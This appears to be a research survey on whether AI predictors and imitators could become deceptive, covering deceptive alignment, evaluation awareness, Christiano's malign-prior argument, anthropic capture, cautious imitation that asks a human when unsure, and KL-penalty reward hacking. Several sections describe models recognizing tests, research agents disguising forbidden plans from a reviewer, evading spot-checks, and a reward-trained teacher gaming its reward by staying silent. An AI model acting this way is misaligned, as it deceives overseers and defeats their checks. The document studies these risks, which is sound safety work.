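Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the simplest solution is a general inductor, which considers every possible source of its data and infers which is most likely. This is dangerous for reasons given below under anthropic capture. A safer predictor would consider only physical processes of data collection, but describing that restriction takes extra bits. A deceptive model could avoid those bits by not storing any rule about how its data is collected. In each case it could instead work out which answer would bring it the most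 power, which during training would be the correct prediction.

A deceptive model does need a camera of another sort, to tell how well it is achieving its own goal. An optimizer that wants as many paperclips as possible, for example, needs some way to count them in any situation. Using Kosoy's rule for weighing hypotheses, one can write the comparison as

P(deceptive) / P(predictor) ≈ 2^(*C*_data − *C*_goal)

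where *C*_data is the number of bits that describe a safe camera and *C*_goal is the number that describe the deceptive model's goal and how to measure it. The formula assumes that both models predict equally well and need the same number of bits for everything else. Hubinger and colleagues think that this difference probably decides how likely deceptive alignment is in a predictor, but they do not estimate it. They suggest shortening *C*_data by collecting data in as simple a way as possible. Developers could also train a separate, fast model of the camera, which might be too fast to work as a general inductor.

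### What the optimizer would have to believe

Cohen and Hutter have two replies to the deceptive alignment argument. The first concerns the beliefs in step 3, which the argument treats as natural because they are true. Cohen and Hutter argue that an internal optimizer does not need these beliefs to help the network predict, which is the only reason it exists. As far as the optimizer can tell, there may be nothing after the next update.

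This extends their case for Model N, in which an optimizer's choices have no effects outside the current computation. An optimizer with that model has no later opportunity to wait for, so it has no reason to behave well in the meantime. Cohen and Hutter add that step 3 assumes the optimizer has an idea of what "it" is. Existing planning programs compare the consequences of actions without identifying themselves with any object in the world, and there is no apparent theoretical limit on how well such programs can perform.

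A network may well store the fact that developers update language models during training, since many documents explain it. But the optimizer would also have to apply that fact to itself, and training on fixed text never rewards this directly.

### A part that only says yes

The second reply is that the optimizer could not protect itself even if it had all these beliefs. One part of a deceptive network, which Cohen and Hutter call the subimitator, must compute what the person would write. During training, the optimizer only starts the subimitator or approves its output, and they observe that something with no intelligence could do that just as well.

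The optimizer can either fully approve the output or not. If it doesn't, the prediction gets worse and training changes the optimizer's weights, as in step 4. If it does, the update will still change many of the network's weights, and the optimizer has no other way to steer those changes. Training should gradually replace the optimizer with a constant "yes" or repurpose its weights for something useful, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator misses.

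A network might use the same weights to imitate and to decide whether to imitate. For this case, Cohen and Hutter imagine a network that names the subject of a picture or the artist of a recording. If developers stop training it on recordings, its ability to name artists will decay as its weights adjust to pictures. The ability to decide whether to imitate should decay in the same way, because a network that always imitates never needs it.

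They do not regard this argument as conclusive, since it depends on the design of the network. It also depends on the optimizer being useless. An update changes a weight only if a small change in that weight would alter the loss, or if some other pressure acts on it, such as a penalty on large weights. A part that approves so firmly that small changes make no difference could therefore last for a long time. And if the same optimizer also decides where the network directs its computation, it contributes to the network's performance, and training will preserve the planning ability while it gradually removes the unused goal. Experiments would be needed to find out how quickly the goal would disappear in that case.

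### Evidence on evaluation awareness

Most of the recent experiments on this subject measure *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A deceptive model would need something like this to know when to behave well. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which models and people largely agreed about which scenarios were real. The clues included unusually formal exchanges and vocabulary typical of tests.

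*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) has the most useful results for predictors because it tested the Olmo3 models at four stages of training. The base models had learned only by prediction. The second stage added supervised fine-tuning on examples, and the third used pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, called Think, added training for reasoning, which developers commonly do with reinforcement learning.

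The researchers wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the network's internal activity across the pairs to get a direction, and scored new prompts by how far the activity pointed along it. They then tested whether the scores separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. They measured the chance that a random conversation scores as more like real use than a random test question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All six models exceeded 0.7 at their best layer, although some layers of the Olmo models did worse than guessing.

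Heidari and colleagues found that the base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation considerably, and later training changed it little. The models rarely mentioned that they might be taking a test. A second model, acting as judge, found at least a weak sign of this in 0.9% of the larger base model's answers, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the Think version. The internal score and the judge's score hardly correlated across prompts, so the absence of any mention of testing in a simulated paper would be little evidence of what the network represents.

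These results show that a model trained only on prediction can distinguish tests from ordinary use. But learning this distinction doesn't require a goal beyond prediction, since different text follows a test question than follows a casual remark. The experiments do not show that the base models connect the distinction to updates of their own weights, which is the belief that Cohen and Hutter doubt. They also do not test the second reply, which is about a part of the model that contributes nothing. The direction survived later training almost unchanged, but it may help the model write good answers.

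In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning made a fine-tuned model more likely to identify an episode as an evaluation when asked, though still less likely than the original model was before fine-tuning.

Behaviour that takes oversight into account is a more direct warning than recognition. The research agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner built sometimes disguised forbidden plans to hide them from a reviewer, but the underlying model had been trained extensively on more than prediction, so the agents' behaviour is weak evidence about pure predictors. To test the deceptive alignment argument for predictors, researchers would need to check whether a model trained only to predict makes different predictions when it has evidence that training is over.

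### Christiano's Cartesian demon

In deceptive alignment, part of the network has a goal of its own. Christiano described a stranger possibility in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The predictor in his argument has no goal except accuracy, and the beings with other goals exist only in one of its hypotheses about where its data come from.

His argument concerns an ideal predictor that treats every computer program as a possible source of its data. It uses the *universal prior*, also known as the Solomonoff prior, which gives a string of data *x* the weight

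M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

where the sum runs over programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is a program's length in bits. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares the weights of the two possible continuations. Short programs that reproduce all the past data dominate the result. No computer can calculate M exactly, but it is a standard model of how an unlimited reasoner would learn.

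Some of these programs simulate whole universes. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that lawful universes may take very few bits to specify, and that intelligent beings would probably evolve in some of them. His example of simple rules producing rich results is Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid turns on or off depending on its neighbours.

Christiano argues that such beings might suspect that they exist inside a program that someone else is using to make predictions, and could then try to influence that person's world. They would pick an important predictor at random, guess what data it has been given, and broadcast those data from a place in their universe that the program might read as its output. Almost every guess would be wrong, but in the few programs where the beings guessed correctly, the output would match the real data, so the predictor would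 have to give those programs weight. At a critical moment the beings would broadcast something else, and the predictor would output it as its prediction. Cohen and Hutter call this the Cartesian Demon Argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing all his experiences.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the idea to a case very similar to simulating a researcher. A human will think for a year in a sealed room, and people use a predictor to forecast what she will write. Beings whose predictions had matched all the earlier data could substitute their own conclusions for hers.

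Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers the argument possibly correct, and not likely correct, for the advanced AI that people will actually build.

### Comparing the lengths of three explanations

Cohen and Hutter accept that the demon hypothesis is coherent but argue that it is too complicated to receive much weight. They compare three explanations of data about human behaviour.

| Explanation | What its description must contain |
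|---|---|
| The data come from Earth | How Earth works, and where on Earth the data come from |
| The data come from a random important world that outsiders could exploit | What makes a world important and exploitable, which such world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |
| Simulated beings are broadcasting data from a random important world that they could exploit | A universe whose beings do this, which important world Earth is, and where on Earth the data come from |

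The last two explanations have most of their bits in common, because both must pick out Earth and then the source of the data on Earth. Let *V* be the number of bits needed to define important and exploitable worlds directly, and *B* the number needed to describe beings who broadcast samples from them. The odds of the beings' explanation against the direct one are then 2^(*V* − *B*). If describing the beings took 40 more bits than the direct definition, the odds would be about one in a trillion.

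Cohen and Hutter believe that *B* is larger. They argue that intelligent beings would not inevitably attempt such a scheme, since it would take a lot of resources, its benefit is very abstract, and the beings would never find out whether it had worked. They also argue that if the explanation with the beings were the simpler one, people should believe that something like a demon is producing their own experiences.

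Christiano stressed in his original post that it takes many bits to specify where in the world a set of data comes from, which seems to make a shorter explanation possible. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings need just as many bits, because they have to guess the same place.

In a later debate with Cohen, Christiano argued that the beings have an advantage in getting their broadcast read. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for choosing which part of that universe becomes the output. Nobody built the cameras on Earth with such rules in mind, whereas the beings could write their message in the most energetic events in their universe, or in a vast number of places. To illustrate, he supposed that one rule in 2^1000 reads a particular camera and one in 2^600 reads the most energetic events, a difference of 400 bits. Cohen objected that the beings cannot learn which rule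 applies, so their intelligence doesn't help them guess. Christiano replied that they could cover many rules at once and ignore those that nobody can influence.

This advantage could make the beings' explanation shorter than the ordinary one about Earth. It helps less against the middle explanation in the table, which samples important worlds directly and does not need to read a message out of anyone's universe. The argument therefore depends on whether a short program can define "important and exploitable" directly, or whether the shortest way to get that idea is to simulate a universe in which beings think of it. No calculation settles this, and intuitive estimates of *V* and *B* differ by far more bits than it would take to change the conclusion.

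*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that if no program can compute the universal prior, beings inside a program cannot use it or simulate someone who does, at least in a strict sense. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence for a different reason. An ideal predictor of this kind does not expect to be running on a computer inside the world it predicts. He considers this a mistake that something might exploit, but he has many reservations about the argument.

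A language model could not simulate a civilization for billions of years to predict a sentence, so a demon could not literally arise inside such a simulation. But a network can give weight to a hypothesis without simulating it in full, just as a person can wonder whether the world is a simulation without building one.

### Anthropic capture

In the less literal worry that Hubinger and colleagues call *anthropic capture*, a predictor comes to believe that its data come from a simulation, so it predicts what the simulation's operator will do next. A future AI might run many simulations of the predictor to exploit this. If the predictor gives enough weight to the possibility that it is in one of them, the AI can influence the predictor's output by choosing what happens in those simulations.

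This could happen because the predictor assigns simulations a high probability from the start, or because a user conditions it on something very improbable. Suppose it initially assigns simulation a probability of one in a million. A user then conditions on a document that would have a one in a billion chance of appearing in the ordinary world, but a one in a thousand chance in a simulation. Multiplying each explanation's initial probability by the chance of the document appearing gives about one in a billion for both, so the predictor now assigns them about equal probability. A heading that announces a complete solution to the alignment problem, dated this year, might be such a document.

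Careful prompting offers limited protection, because anything a user adds as evidence of the real world could also appear in a simulation. Users can keep their conditions as likely as possible, but this restricts what research they can ask for. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a predictor whose model of its camera is fixed and physical. Such a predictor would ignore simulated data even if its world model included simulations, because that data comes from a different camera. A general inductor would include simulated data automatically, because it searches over all possible sources.

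Thinking about simulations does not help a network predict its training data, so the network may never devote capacity to it. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a reasonable hope unless the network learns a very general method of inference. They also consider a predictor that recognizes that simulations are possible but refuses to let this affect its output, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Such a predictor would have to be more like an agent, which they are trying to avoid. They conclude that real confidence would probably require tools for looking inside the network.

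### Checking predictions about a world that never existed

If a model predicts tomorrow's weather or the next paper by a living researcher, someone can wait and check the prediction against what happens. No one can do that for a paper that a researcher would have written in 2050, or in a present where the field had received ten times as much money. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that simulating people in such worlds makes it easier for a model to deceive, since it can output almost anything without being proved wrong.

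Developers can hold back papers that the researcher has written from training and measure how well the model predicts them. But a deceptive optimizer that recognized the test would do as well as an honest predictor, so the result would not change the relative odds of the two. The test would also fail to detect a demon that predicts accurately until it is asked an important question.

Even when developers can find out the truth, occasional checks offer only modest protection. If they check a random fraction *f* of a model's outputs, and *n* outputs are dishonest, the chance that they check none of the dishonest ones is (1 − *f*)^*n*. With checks on 5% of outputs, a single dishonest paper goes unchecked 95% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues add that a deceptive model might predict when it will be checked, do catastrophic damage with one output, or find another way to affect the world. They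 would rather prevent deceptive models from arising than try to contain them.

Some checks work regardless of which world the paper describes. A reader can verify a proof line by line, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest checking whether a predicted world changes over time in believable ways, though they call this a fuzzy test. Such checks help least with conceptual research, where a reader who cannot fully judge an argument has to rely on the judgement of the person who made it. A simulated researcher's name also matters most there, but the reader cannot find out whether she would have written the argument.

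The real researcher can sometimes settle a question about her actual circumstances by writing the passage herself. An imitator can therefore ask her when it is unsure, but she can't supply what she would have written if her life had been different.

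## Imitators that ask the real researcher when unsure

An imitator that can consult the target researcher needs a rule for when to do so. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose one and prove that it limits how far the imitation can go wrong. Their imitator considers many models of the researcher. It acts for her when the plausible models agree about what she would do, and the more they disagree, the more likely it is to ask her to decide.

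The paper calls the person a demonstrator and her choices actions. If she is a researcher, an action could be the next token or the next paragraph of a paper, and when the imitator asks her, she writes it herself.

### Taking the lowest probability

Each model is a program that reads everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each action the researcher might take next. Its weight is the imitator's current degree of belief in it. Whenever the researcher chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to her choice, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged because they are not evidence about her.

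Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose. Suppose four models have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The imitator keeps the third model because 0.15 is more than a tenth of 0.95, the combined weight of the first three, and drops the fourth because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and is more cautious.

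The imitator then gives each action *a* the lowest probability that any of the remaining models π′ gives it, and uses what is left over as the probability θ of asking the researcher:

π_imitator(*a*) = min π′(*a*)

θ = 1 − Σ π_imitator(*a*)

Suppose that two models remain and there are two possible actions, *x* and *y*.

| | Action *x* | Action *y* | Ask the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
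| Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If Model 1 is correct, the researcher chooses *x* 90% of the time when asked, so the total probability of *x* is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87, and that of *y* is 0.13. On her own she would choose *y* with probability 0.10, so the imitation is slightly off. But as long as the correct model is among those kept, this procedure never makes an action more than 1 + θ (here 1.3) times as likely as it would be if she chose alone.

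### What a corrupted model can do

One of the models might be corrupted: it predicts the researcher well until an important moment, then predicts something that serves another purpose. It could be a deceptive optimizer or a hypothesis like Christiano's Cartesian demon.

Suppose the researcher is about to propose a safety test for a new AI system. The correct model gives a sound test a probability of 0.999 and a subtly flawed one 0.001. A corrupted model gives the sound test 0.05 and the flawed one 0.95. The imitator proposes each test with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.05 for the sound test and 0.001 for the flawed one, and asks the researcher with the remaining probability of about 0.95. If she then writes the sound test, the corrupted model's weight relative to the correct one falls by a factor of about 20.

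A corrupted model can therefore lower the imitator's probability for an action, but can't raise it above what the correct model allows. It can waste the researcher's time by making the imitator ask more questions, and it can tilt the results slightly, as when the probability of *y* rose from 0.10 to 0.13. An ordinary Bayesian predictor lacks this protection because it averages its models according to their weights. If the corrupted model had most of the weight, the average would favour the flawed test.

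All of this depends on the imitator keeping the correct model. If it drops that model and the remaining ones agree on the flawed test, it will propose the test without asking the researcher.

### The two main theorems

Cohen and colleagues (2022) assume realizability, meaning that the correct model is on the imitator's list from the start. Let *w* be its initial weight. If the designers set α below *w*, the probability that the correct model always stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/*w*. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*. The designers therefore have to estimate *w*, but the paper gives no general method.

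One theorem shows that questions become rare. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t* and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12)

where the sum runs over all future steps. Since the sum of the cubes is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink. The questions need not stop altogether. If θₜ fell as 1/√*t*, for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never entirely finish.

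The other theorem concerns events that would be unlikely if the researcher made every choice herself. Over any fixed number of steps, as the probability of such an event under the researcher approaches zero, so does the probability that it happens under the imitator while the correct model is among those kept. The theorem also assumes what the paper calls fairness, which means that neither the world nor the researcher responds differently to an action depending on who chose it. Simulated research could violate this assumption, for example if colleagues read a paper less carefully because they thought the real researcher had written every word.

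Unlike earlier formal work on imitation, these results do not assume that the world restarts after a mistake. They also allow the person to behave randomly and to change over time. Small errors can still compound, because each step can multiply the probability of a bad sequence of actions by up to 1 + θ. The overall distortion is limited only if θ becomes small, which is why the second theorem depends on the first.

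### An imitation travel agent

Cohen and colleagues (2022) illustrate the imitator with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and she includes each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her. A client quits when the recommendations are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

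In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests in about three eighths of the steps, so the agent handled roughly 4% of the requests.

The theorems guarantee far less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on the probability of a bad event falls below 1 only if its probability under the travel agent is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹), which is impossible for practical purposes. The guarantee is much better for an action that the person would never take, because the correct model gives that action a probability of exactly zero, and the imitator cannot choose it while that model is among those kept. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on *w* a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could reduce it.

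Even 4% might be too many questions for simulated researchers. If a thousand copies worked at a hundred times human speed and asked at that rate, they would need 4,000 people to answer them. The rate should fall over time, and copies could share answers, but the speed that makes simulation attractive also means that each copy loses more working time while it waits for an answer.

### How many questions it takes

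Cohen announced the work in 2021 in a forum post titled *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and much of the discussion was about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. One participant imagined *N* equally plausible models and *N* important decisions, with a different wrong model predicting an incorrect action at each decision. The imitator would have to ask every time, because each question would eliminate only one model. The number of questions would therefore grow in proportion to 1/*w*, where *w* is the initial weight of a correct model of the human, which the participant thought was probably below 2^(−10¹⁴).

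Cohen agreed that the worst case was at least this bad, but thought it unrealistic. Most wrong models make mistakes on ordinary text. One paragraph by the researcher would probably eliminate at least half of the models that started with more weight than the correct one, so the number of questions should at first grow only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. After that, the number depends on how much weight the corrupted models have compared with the correct one.

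Another participant made this more precise for a simplified case with two possible actions and models that make definite predictions. Let ε be an upper limit on the total initial weight of the corrupted models, and δ a lower limit on the weight of the correct one. The imitator acts when the models favouring one action outweigh the others by more than ε, or when no model favours the other action. Otherwise it asks. As long as much more than ε of the original weight remains, each question removes roughly half of it. After that, each question removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more. The total is approximately

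log(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 2⁻¹⁰ and δ is 2⁻¹⁴, this comes to 10 + 16 = 26 questions. But if the shortest corrupted model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the shortest correct one, ε/δ is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the method is useless.

Cohen's best guess was that a corrupted model takes more bits to describe than a correct one, because it has to compute both what the researcher would do and when to predict something else. Removing the second part should leave a simpler model that is correct. His critic answered that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole. A short program might generate a long description of the researcher and then run it, much as Kosoy's reasoner infers features of a brain. Cohen's argument works only if one can separate this inference from the corrupted purpose without adding much length. The critic also pointed out that if correct models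 were simpler, the imitator would not need to ask questions, because it could just use the simplest model.

Cohen and his critic also disagreed about timing. One question can expose every model that makes a false prediction at that moment, so corrupted models would use up the researcher's patience only if they acted at different times. Cohen doubted that they would, because a model that acts early and gets caught gains nothing by making things easier for the rest. His critic replied that if there are more corrupted models than questions anyone is willing to answer, some good opportunity must pass without a question, and a competent model would choose it. Other participants suggested that some corrupted models might have similar enough goals to cooperate.

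### Real networks and the missing researcher

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* argues that realizability is a less demanding assumption here than in many other theories, because the imitator only has to be bigger than the person it models and does not have to represent a world that includes itself. The published paper acknowledges that the assumption will often fail, because any computational model of a person differs somewhat from the person. Cohen and his co-authors think a close approximation might be enough, but they have not proved it.

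The calculation is also intractable because it requires keeping track of an enormous number of models, whereas ordinary training produces one network. Hubinger at first objected that the post had assumed the inner alignment problem away. He withdrew the objection after realizing that the Bayesian calculation was meant to represent the training process, not the trained network, and became more enthusiastic about the work. But he still thought most of the danger lies in the ways gradient descent differs from ideal Bayesian reasoning. If training is roughly a search for the single most probable model, it is hard to recover the others that the imitator needs to compare.

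One suggestion was to train several networks from different random starting points and have the system ask the researcher when they disagree. Hubinger replied that networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. Another participant thought several networks would still be safer than one, but worried that they would share errors, in which case none of them might resemble the researcher where it matters. Cohen agreed that such errors were possible and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning.

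This limits what we can infer from whether the networks agree. If five networks disagree about a proposed experiment, there is good reason to ask the researcher. But if they agree, they could still all be wrong, because they may have learned the same substitute for her judgement from the same papers.

### Staying close to an imitator

When developers train an imitator further with rewards, they often include a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the new system π close to the original predictor π₀. In the simplest version, training maximizes

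E_π[*r*(*x*)] − D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r*(*x*) is the reward for a text *x*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best possible system is then

π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The reward acts like evidence that updates the original predictor, which fits the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. A text that the predictor would almost never write can still become likely if its reward is high enough.

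Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain why this penalty can fail with a Bayesian imitator. Training an imitator keeps the divergence from the researcher to the imitator small, but safety depends on the divergence from the new system to the researcher. Suppose the researcher never fabricates a result, while the imitator does so once in a thousand papers. The divergence from her to the imitator is only 0.001 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit). The penalty is zero for a new system identical to the imitator, but the divergence from that system to the researcher is infinite, because it sometimes does something she never would.

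A Bayesian imitator must give some probability to reward-seeking behaviour in new situations. Any model of the researcher has an altered version that behaves identically until some event *E* first happens, then searches for a way to earn nearly the maximum reward and carries it out. *E* might be the date 2040 appearing at the top of a paper. If *E* has never happened, both versions fit everything the researcher has written equally well. The altered version's only disadvantage is that it takes Δ more bits to describe, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original model's weight.

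A system trained for reward can therefore switch to the altered behaviour when *E* happens, for a one-time penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long the behaviour continues. The extra description has to specify the event, the reward and a number used in the search. Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple and a short program can compute that number.

More data from the researcher hardly helps, because it rules out only the altered versions that depend on events already in the data, and other simple events have yet to happen. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They assume that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward is often dangerous, because the reward only approximates what people want.

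### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens in a real model. They had Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only by prediction, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. A second system, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

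The researchers gave the teacher a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats for diverging from Mixtral over the whole conversation. If the teacher always does something that Mixtral would do with probability *p*, the divergence is ln(1/*p*). A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the teacher always do something that Mixtral would do in about 1 in 22,000 conversations.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Empty replies counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and little to continue it. With 10 nats, it could not establish the silence as firmly, but it used almost the whole budget trying and had moderate success.

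GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. It preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat teacher's 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat teacher's 84.7% of the time. Making conversations longer without increasing the budget did not make silence less frequent. With 20 nats, silence became more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should pay attention to total divergence, not divergence per token.

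The researchers also doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data had a teacher who kept saying nothing. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the model imitating them, as the theory predicts. The evidence covers one older model and one artificial task, in seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned to earn much reward. The experiment also did not test the theory's claim that behaviour earning nearly the maximum reward is simple because it earns that much, since silence is simple for other reasons. The harm it showed was bad teaching, which is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

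### From "wouldn't" to "mightn't"

The remedy is to measure divergence from the imitator that takes the lowest probability, instead of from an ordinary Bayesian imitator. If the correct model is among those kept, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the researcher would. Any system π must then diverge from the cautious imitator at least as much as it diverges from her:

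D_KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ D_KL(π ‖ researcher)

A system that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the researcher. If she would never fabricate a result, the system cannot fabricate one either. Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1, and any action may then diverge greatly from it, so the system must be able to decline to act and preferably ask the researcher. The cautious imitator shares the earlier one's limitations. Nobody has a practical way to approximate it, so the experiment with Mixtral did not test the remedy. Cohen and colleagues think that groups of networks might be a step towards an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend them where a catastrophe is possible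 unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the restriction on diverging from the imitator to limit performance to a decently superhuman level, below the best possible.

### Wyeth's gradual upload

Cole Wyeth proposes basing alignment on faithful imitation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025). He starts from the idea that a person could trust a faster digital copy of her own brain, at least if she treated it well. Since nobody can yet make such a copy by scanning a brain, he suggests training a model that gradually learns to simulate one person from her behaviour and other evidence. The result would be close to the ideal upload that Wentworth contrasted with a predictor of research papers.

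Wyeth accepts Yudkowsky's argument that predicting a person can be harder than simulating her, and that training a predictor might produce a superintelligent internal optimizer. But he points out that predicting is no harder than simulating when the available information fully determines the person's actions, because running the simulation once then gives the correct prediction. He therefore suggests making prediction much easier by giving the model recordings of the person's brain activity and other measurements of her body.

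Giving the model recordings of the researcher's brain would help with a paper whose abstract comes before the derivation. She has found the result by the time she types the abstract, so the recordings might contain some trace of it, and the model would have less reason to derive it independently. However, the model might learn only to read off decisions she had already made. Wyeth proposes supplying older and older recordings as training goes on, so that the model has to simulate more of the thinking in between. As the recordings get older, the model again has more reason to derive the result itself, so the approach depends on the model learning to simulate her before that happens.

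He also advises developers to train the model from scratch instead of starting from a large existing one, so that it is unlikely to begin much smarter than the person. He thinks the hardest part is ensuring that the model never needs to predict the outside world, which would require a very carefully controlled training environment. He suspects that imitation with very large networks is unsafe without further precautions.

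Wyeth expects that the method, even if it worked, would improve more slowly with added computation than today's approach of training a large model and then applying reinforcement learning. He hopes a faithful simulation could do alignment research perhaps a hundred times faster than a person. But developers of more dangerous systems would have to pause while it worked, or the simulated researcher would have to find a safe way to improve itself.

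### Byrnes's objection about learning

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in a debate with Wyeth that a frozen imitator cannot replace a person who keeps learning. A researcher who spends six months on an unfamiliar problem understands it differently at the end because her brain has changed. A language model can use new information in its current text, but its weights stay the same unless further training changes them. Byrnes thinks using information in the current text is enough to reproduce what people work out in seconds, but not what they work out in weeks or months.

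Byrnes illustrated the point with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself and updating its network. Suppose it learns chess up to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stops. Developers train a second network on a complete record of this improvement and freeze its weights. He considers it very unlikely that the second network could continue the process by itself to a rating of 3500, far beyond any human, because copying the process by which AlphaZero improves is much harder than copying AlphaZero at one moment.

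Wyeth agreed that this would fail with current methods, but thought a future imitator could succeed if it had access to the same simulated games and could play about as many of them. More generally, he argued that because people learn, a good enough imitation of a person would learn too, and in the same way. He did not propose adding a separate learning process with a different objective. Byrnes pointed out that such a process might make the imitator capable enough but would undermine the argument for safety, as in the Pac-Man example.

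Byrnes restated his objection in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In the discussion, he argued that Bayesian inference can do no better than the hypotheses available to it, and that the correct hypothesis here is far outside what a real network can represent. This is the realizability problem again. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theory, a model of the researcher can use her whole history, so the available hypotheses can include a program that learns over months exactly as she does. If they include only frozen networks that cannot do this, the theorems do not apply to her.

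Asking the researcher gives the imitator only part of what it lacks. Her answers update its beliefs about her and may pass on what she has learned since the last question. But an imitator working on a new problem at a hundred times her speed would soon reach questions that she hasn't spent six months thinking about either. Unless it waited for her to catch up, she could answer them only from her current understanding.

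## Asking for the work of researchers in a future that has not happened

A researcher who needs six months to understand a new problem can't tell an imitator today what she will think by then. A user could try to skip the wait by asking the predictor for the paper she would write afterwards. Wentworth's example is a prompt for one of his own forum posts from 2050. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking for the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in that year. An accurate answer would let people read decades of research before anyone had done it. The distant date matters because the user wants ideas that nobody has had yet. Wentworth points out that if he spent the next few decades repeating himself, his 2050 posts would be easy to predict and not worth asking for.

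### What a prompt can change

Putting "2050" at the top of a prompt gives the predictor what Hubinger and colleagues call an *observation conditional*, a condition on what the model's data would show rather than on what is true in the world. The date therefore does not ensure that the simulated researcher is really in 2050. Similarly, if a security camera monitors a vault, a user can ask what follows if the camera shows a diamond, but not what follows if the diamond is really there.

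Let *T* be the text of the prompt, *x* a possible continuation, and *w* a possible state of the world. An accurate predictor gives

P(*x* | *T*) = Σ P(*w* | *T*) P(*x* | *w*, *T*), with P(*w* | *T*) ∝ P(*w*) P(*T* | *w*)

where the sum runs over all the states *w*. The user chooses *T*, and the predictor infers *w*.

A *counterfactual* alters the world at a chosen point and follows the consequences. Suppose a user wants research from a world in which governments halt the development of advanced AI in 2030. With a counterfactual query, the user could impose the halt and ask what researchers would write afterward. A prompt, however, can only include news reports of the halt. Such reports would appear if the halt happened, but also in a novel or in a world where an AI system had planted them, and the predictor divides its probability among all these possibilities.

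*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a forum post on how to use prompts of this kind, has the user write a collection of fake press statements, news articles and research publications in which everyone suddenly agrees that alignment is important. The user then adds a title such as "Overview of Alignment Research 2020-2030" and runs the model. The post acknowledges that a very capable model might recognize even careful forgeries.

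Wentworth imagines a stable setting for uploaded researchers, where no AI ever takes over. This is a counterfactual world, and a prompt can't get the network to simulate it. Someone would have to modify the network's internals. When he wrote, researchers had begun to get decent answers to simple counterfactual questions this way, but he doubted that the method could handle a world in which AI does not take over and the alignment problem gets solved.

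### Whether the model takes the date seriously

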